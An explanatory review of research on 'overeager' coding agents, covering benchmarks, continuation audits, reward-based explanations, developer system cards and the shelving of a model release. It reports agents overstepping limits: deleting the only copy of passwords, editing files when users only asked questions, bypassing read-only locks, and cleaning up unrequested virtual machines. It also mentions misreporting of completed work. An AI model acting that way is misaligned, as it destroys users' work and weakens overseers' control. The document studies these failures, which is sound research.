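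Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the agents deleted the passwords, and one of those three, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed all three.

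### Defining and recording an overeager action

Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if the user did not authorize it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. In symbols, an action op is overeager when

op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

Here A is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or by implication. W(op) is whatever the action changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds login keys. An agent can therefore freely read ordinary files, and a plan it never carries out doesn't count.

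A is the difficult part, because someone who asks an agent to tidy up doesn't list what it must leave alone. For each scenario, the researchers decide in advance what is forbidden by writing *traps*, rules that fire when the agent does a particular forbidden thing. They then test whether the traps distinguish careful from careless behaviour by running three scripted agents through the scenario, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They keep the scenario only if each agent triggers every trap that a more cautious one does, and the overeager agent triggers at least one that the cautious agent avoids. The task must also be possible without triggering any trap. The final benchmark has 500 scenarios in 24 categories.

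Modified versions of common commands such as `rm` (delete) and `mv` (move) log each time an agent uses them. The agent's built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files don't go through the command line, so the framework's own event record serves as a second log. Snapshots of the files before and after each run show what changed. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, then determine whether the agent triggered any trap.

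A person reviewed 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every overeager one, but 24% of the runs the rules flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one category, where a trap could fire on an empty record. That category was among the five most frequent in most combinations of framework and model, so the rates below are probably somewhat too high. However, the rules would miss an unrequested rewrite of a neighbouring function unless someone had written a trap for it.

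### When the prompt states the scope

For 76 of their scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt that were identical except for a passage headed "Scope of consent", which described what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager, scope stated | Overeager, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
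| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, this is a rise from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. The researchers conclude that a benchmark whose prompts spell out the limits tests whether an agent can follow written limits, but doesn't show how well it infers limits for itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers also varied the style of the prompt, the clutter in the folder and the choice of traps, it shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 for GLM-4.6. They had picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the larger figure as an upper bound. A second run of the MiniMax scenarios without the scope passage gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

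The result still differs from the experiments on word limits, where models often broke a limit written in the prompt. The coding agents mostly kept to a written limit and went too far when the prompt omitted the limit.

### The framework around the model

On the full benchmark, the framework mattered more than the model.

| Framework | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
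| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three let the model carry on by default. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Asking didn't seem to reduce the amount of work completed, but the researchers dropped OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make both its overeager rate and its completion rate look better than they should.

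*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, complicates this. It tested four frameworks with five models each, running each pair 500 times. Agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

These are not natural rates, because SNARE looks for the scenarios that cause trouble. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overeager action and by how the prompt or files express the user's permission. For each group it keeps a running estimate of how often the agent goes too far, in the form of a probability distribution:

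Beta(1 + overeager runs, 1 + other runs)

Before each round, the program draws a random number from every group's distribution and favours the groups with the highest draws, a method called *Thompson sampling*. A group with three overeager runs out of four has an average draw of 0.67, while an untried group averages 0.5, so the first usually draws the higher number but the second sometimes does. Each of the 24 kinds of action must receive at least 15 of the 500 runs, which takes up 360 and leaves 140 for wherever the agent is most prone to overreach. SNARE also adds one or two nudges towards overreach to each scenario's prompt or files.

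The sampling and the nudges also don't explain why OpenHands moved from the bottom to the top. The second study used newer versions of some models and added a general rule that counts any file the agent creates or deletes without being asked. A framework that leaves working files behind could often violate that rule, though this is a guess. Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation in SNARE to the framework, 21% to the model and 23% to particular combinations of the two. Both studies show that the framework matters a great deal, but the evidence that asking first keeps the rate low comes from the earlier one.

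### Continuing real sessions

Capable models may also recognize an invented scenario as a test and behave better. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore started from 100 recordings of real Claude Code sessions from 41 public software projects, excluding sessions with known misbehaviour. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. The agent under test then continued from the cut for up to three exchanges, while a second model, the *auditor*, played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. A judge read the whole transcript but scored only the part after the cut.

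The continuations looked about as realistic as the sessions they came from. When another AI judge compared transcripts with genuine ones, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch 29%. The agent voiced some suspicion that it was being tested in five of 900 audits.

In the scenario closest to ordinary use, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went beyond reading in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked why it had chosen a silent fallback and whether this would create duplicate tasks, Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and made edits in three files, including one edit the user had never mentioned. When asked whether something was feasible, DeepSeek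 built it.

A person who checked ten of these verdicts agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as overreach even though it broke the stated rule. By the researchers' weighted estimate, excluding such edits might remove roughly half of the flagged cases. A DeepSeek model served as both judge and auditor, which could have affected DeepSeek's score. Most sessions contained little or no overreach, and the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a broader scale from 1 to 10.

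Lim and Neo also tested what happens when a file the agent needs to change is read-only. Each of the three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. The researchers then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed the lock, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. So an unclear boundary accounts for nearly all of this behaviour in two models and most of it in the third.

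### What could make an agent overeager

These studies vary the prompt, the framework and the choice of finished model, but not the training reward, so they can't show whether a reward taught the behaviour.

A reward for completing tasks is the possible cause most similar to those in the earlier sections. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes the rewards for coding models as typically binary. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on practical experience with such rewards, points out that a binary reward doesn't distinguish better fixes from worse ones. If the reward is 1 whenever the bug is fixed, an agent that fixes the bug but also deletes a folder without being asked still gets 1.

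As with the rewards for correct maths answers, a reward that ignores a behaviour doesn't by itself push a model towards it. But a model may finish a task while doing more than it was asked, and it usually doesn't finish when it stops to ask. Suppose a model in training faces unclear tasks and stops to ask in half of its attempts, which earns 0 because nobody is there to answer. It completes the task in 30% of attempts and fails in 20%. Half of the completed attempts, or 15% of the total, include an unrequested change.

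With β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the weight of each completed attempt by e² ≈ 7.39. Asking falls from 50% of attempts to 17%, and attempts with an unrequested change rise from 15% to 38%, even though a completed attempt is no more likely to include one than before. Deducting 0.5 for each unrequested change would limit their share to 18%, still above the original 15%, and deducting the full 1 would reduce it to 8%. These numbers are invented, and real training may leave asking unrewarded more or less often.

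Raters who like thoroughness could have a similar effect. Preference data for written answers favour longer ones, and a rater who reads only an agent's summary of its work may like three extra improvements without learning that the agent also deleted a file. This extrapolates from text to actions, though, and a rater who had to work with the changed code might well rate it lower.

There is direct evidence that permissive frameworks and ambiguous requests matter, since researchers varied both and the rate of overeager actions changed. The reward may still play a part. A framework that requires approval before acting can stop a trained habit from showing, and a vague request gives the habit more opportunity to show. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned about the user's message, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and edited the file. Training could have made that edit more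 or less likely.

The differences between models suggest that training plays some part. All three models Lim and Neo tested continued the same 100 sessions in the same simple framework, yet Kimi K3 acted on questions about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra. The models differ in their data, size and methods as well as their rewards, so the comparison can't show which part of training was responsible.

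### What developers say about the cause

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of that model, describes the problem most directly. It lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation and attributes it to training that emphasizes long, difficult tasks. The company warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or the project's instruction file.

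This explanation comes from people who know how the model was trained, and it fits Lim and Neo's results. But it was made after the fact, without comparing the model to a version trained differently. The model could also have learned the behaviour from example sessions of long tasks, even if the reward didn't encourage it.

OpenAI has compared successive models by having them continue recorded coding sessions of its own staff from the same point. Another model simulates the responses of outside tools, and an automated monitor classifies what the models do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking overall, nearly always in minor ways. The behaviours that increased included treating existing work as its own, ignoring the user's limits on what code to change, and acting when the user was only asking questions. In the second case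 the user had stated limits, so a failure to specify the scope can't explain the behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took more serious actions beyond the user's intent than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. One case involved both overshoot and task substitution. The user had authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and ran the cleanup on those, possibly destroying unsaved work.

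Since both models continued the same sessions, the requests can't explain the increase. OpenAI describes such behaviour as a mixture of eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, which treats anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that the increase comes partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at its highest levels of reasoning effort, and it has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. Rewarding a model for completing hard tasks is an obvious way to make it persistent, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't identify what in training made Sol more persistent.

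### Training agents to leave other work alone

Developers can also train agents to stay within the scope of a request. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained agents to undo their own changes at the end of long sessions while preserving simulated user work in the same files. This matters because the simplest way to undo an agent's changes is to reset the whole project, which also erases the user's edits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at removing only the agent's work.

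OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts to keep agents from overwriting users' data, and it wanted to train GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those prompts. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also requires completing the task. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the training against overwrites.

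GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as its predecessor on the behaviour OpenAI had trained and tested, but it went beyond the user's intent more often in the simulated staff sessions. What it learned about overwriting files may not have carried over to virtual machines and other things an agent can damage. This would resemble the rewards that check some constraints and miss others. However, the two measurements use different tasks, and the overwrite test is deliberately hard, so they may not be comparable.

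In a smaller example, an out-of-scope edit earns less than a failed repair. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains an agent to repair code without touching the tests. A repair earns the most if it solves the whole problem at the first attempt, somewhat less if it does so after revision, and partial credit if it passes only the selected test. Failing that test still earns 0.1, but changing a forbidden test earns 0. The rule covers only the test files, so an agent could still rewrite much of the project around the bug without being penalized under it.

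A reward could instead be based on the steps an agent takes. *Agent trajectories as programs* proposes a scoring scheme that deducts 0.15 for five edits in a row and 0.05 if the agent's first edit comes before it has searched or read anything. These penalties might discourage careless editing, but they don't depend on what the user asked for. An agent that reads a file and then rewrites it would avoid both, even if the user never asked it to change that file.

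### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

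The model had improved in another respect, showing less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's remark that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. In the invented example above, a completion reward produces the same combination of more finished tasks and fewer questions. But a developer could get the same result in other ways, such as training on examples of agents that never give up.

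In the public remarks reported by the three outlets, OpenAI didn't say how often these failures occur or attribute them to a particular reward or stage of training. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline while it continues to work on the underlying model.
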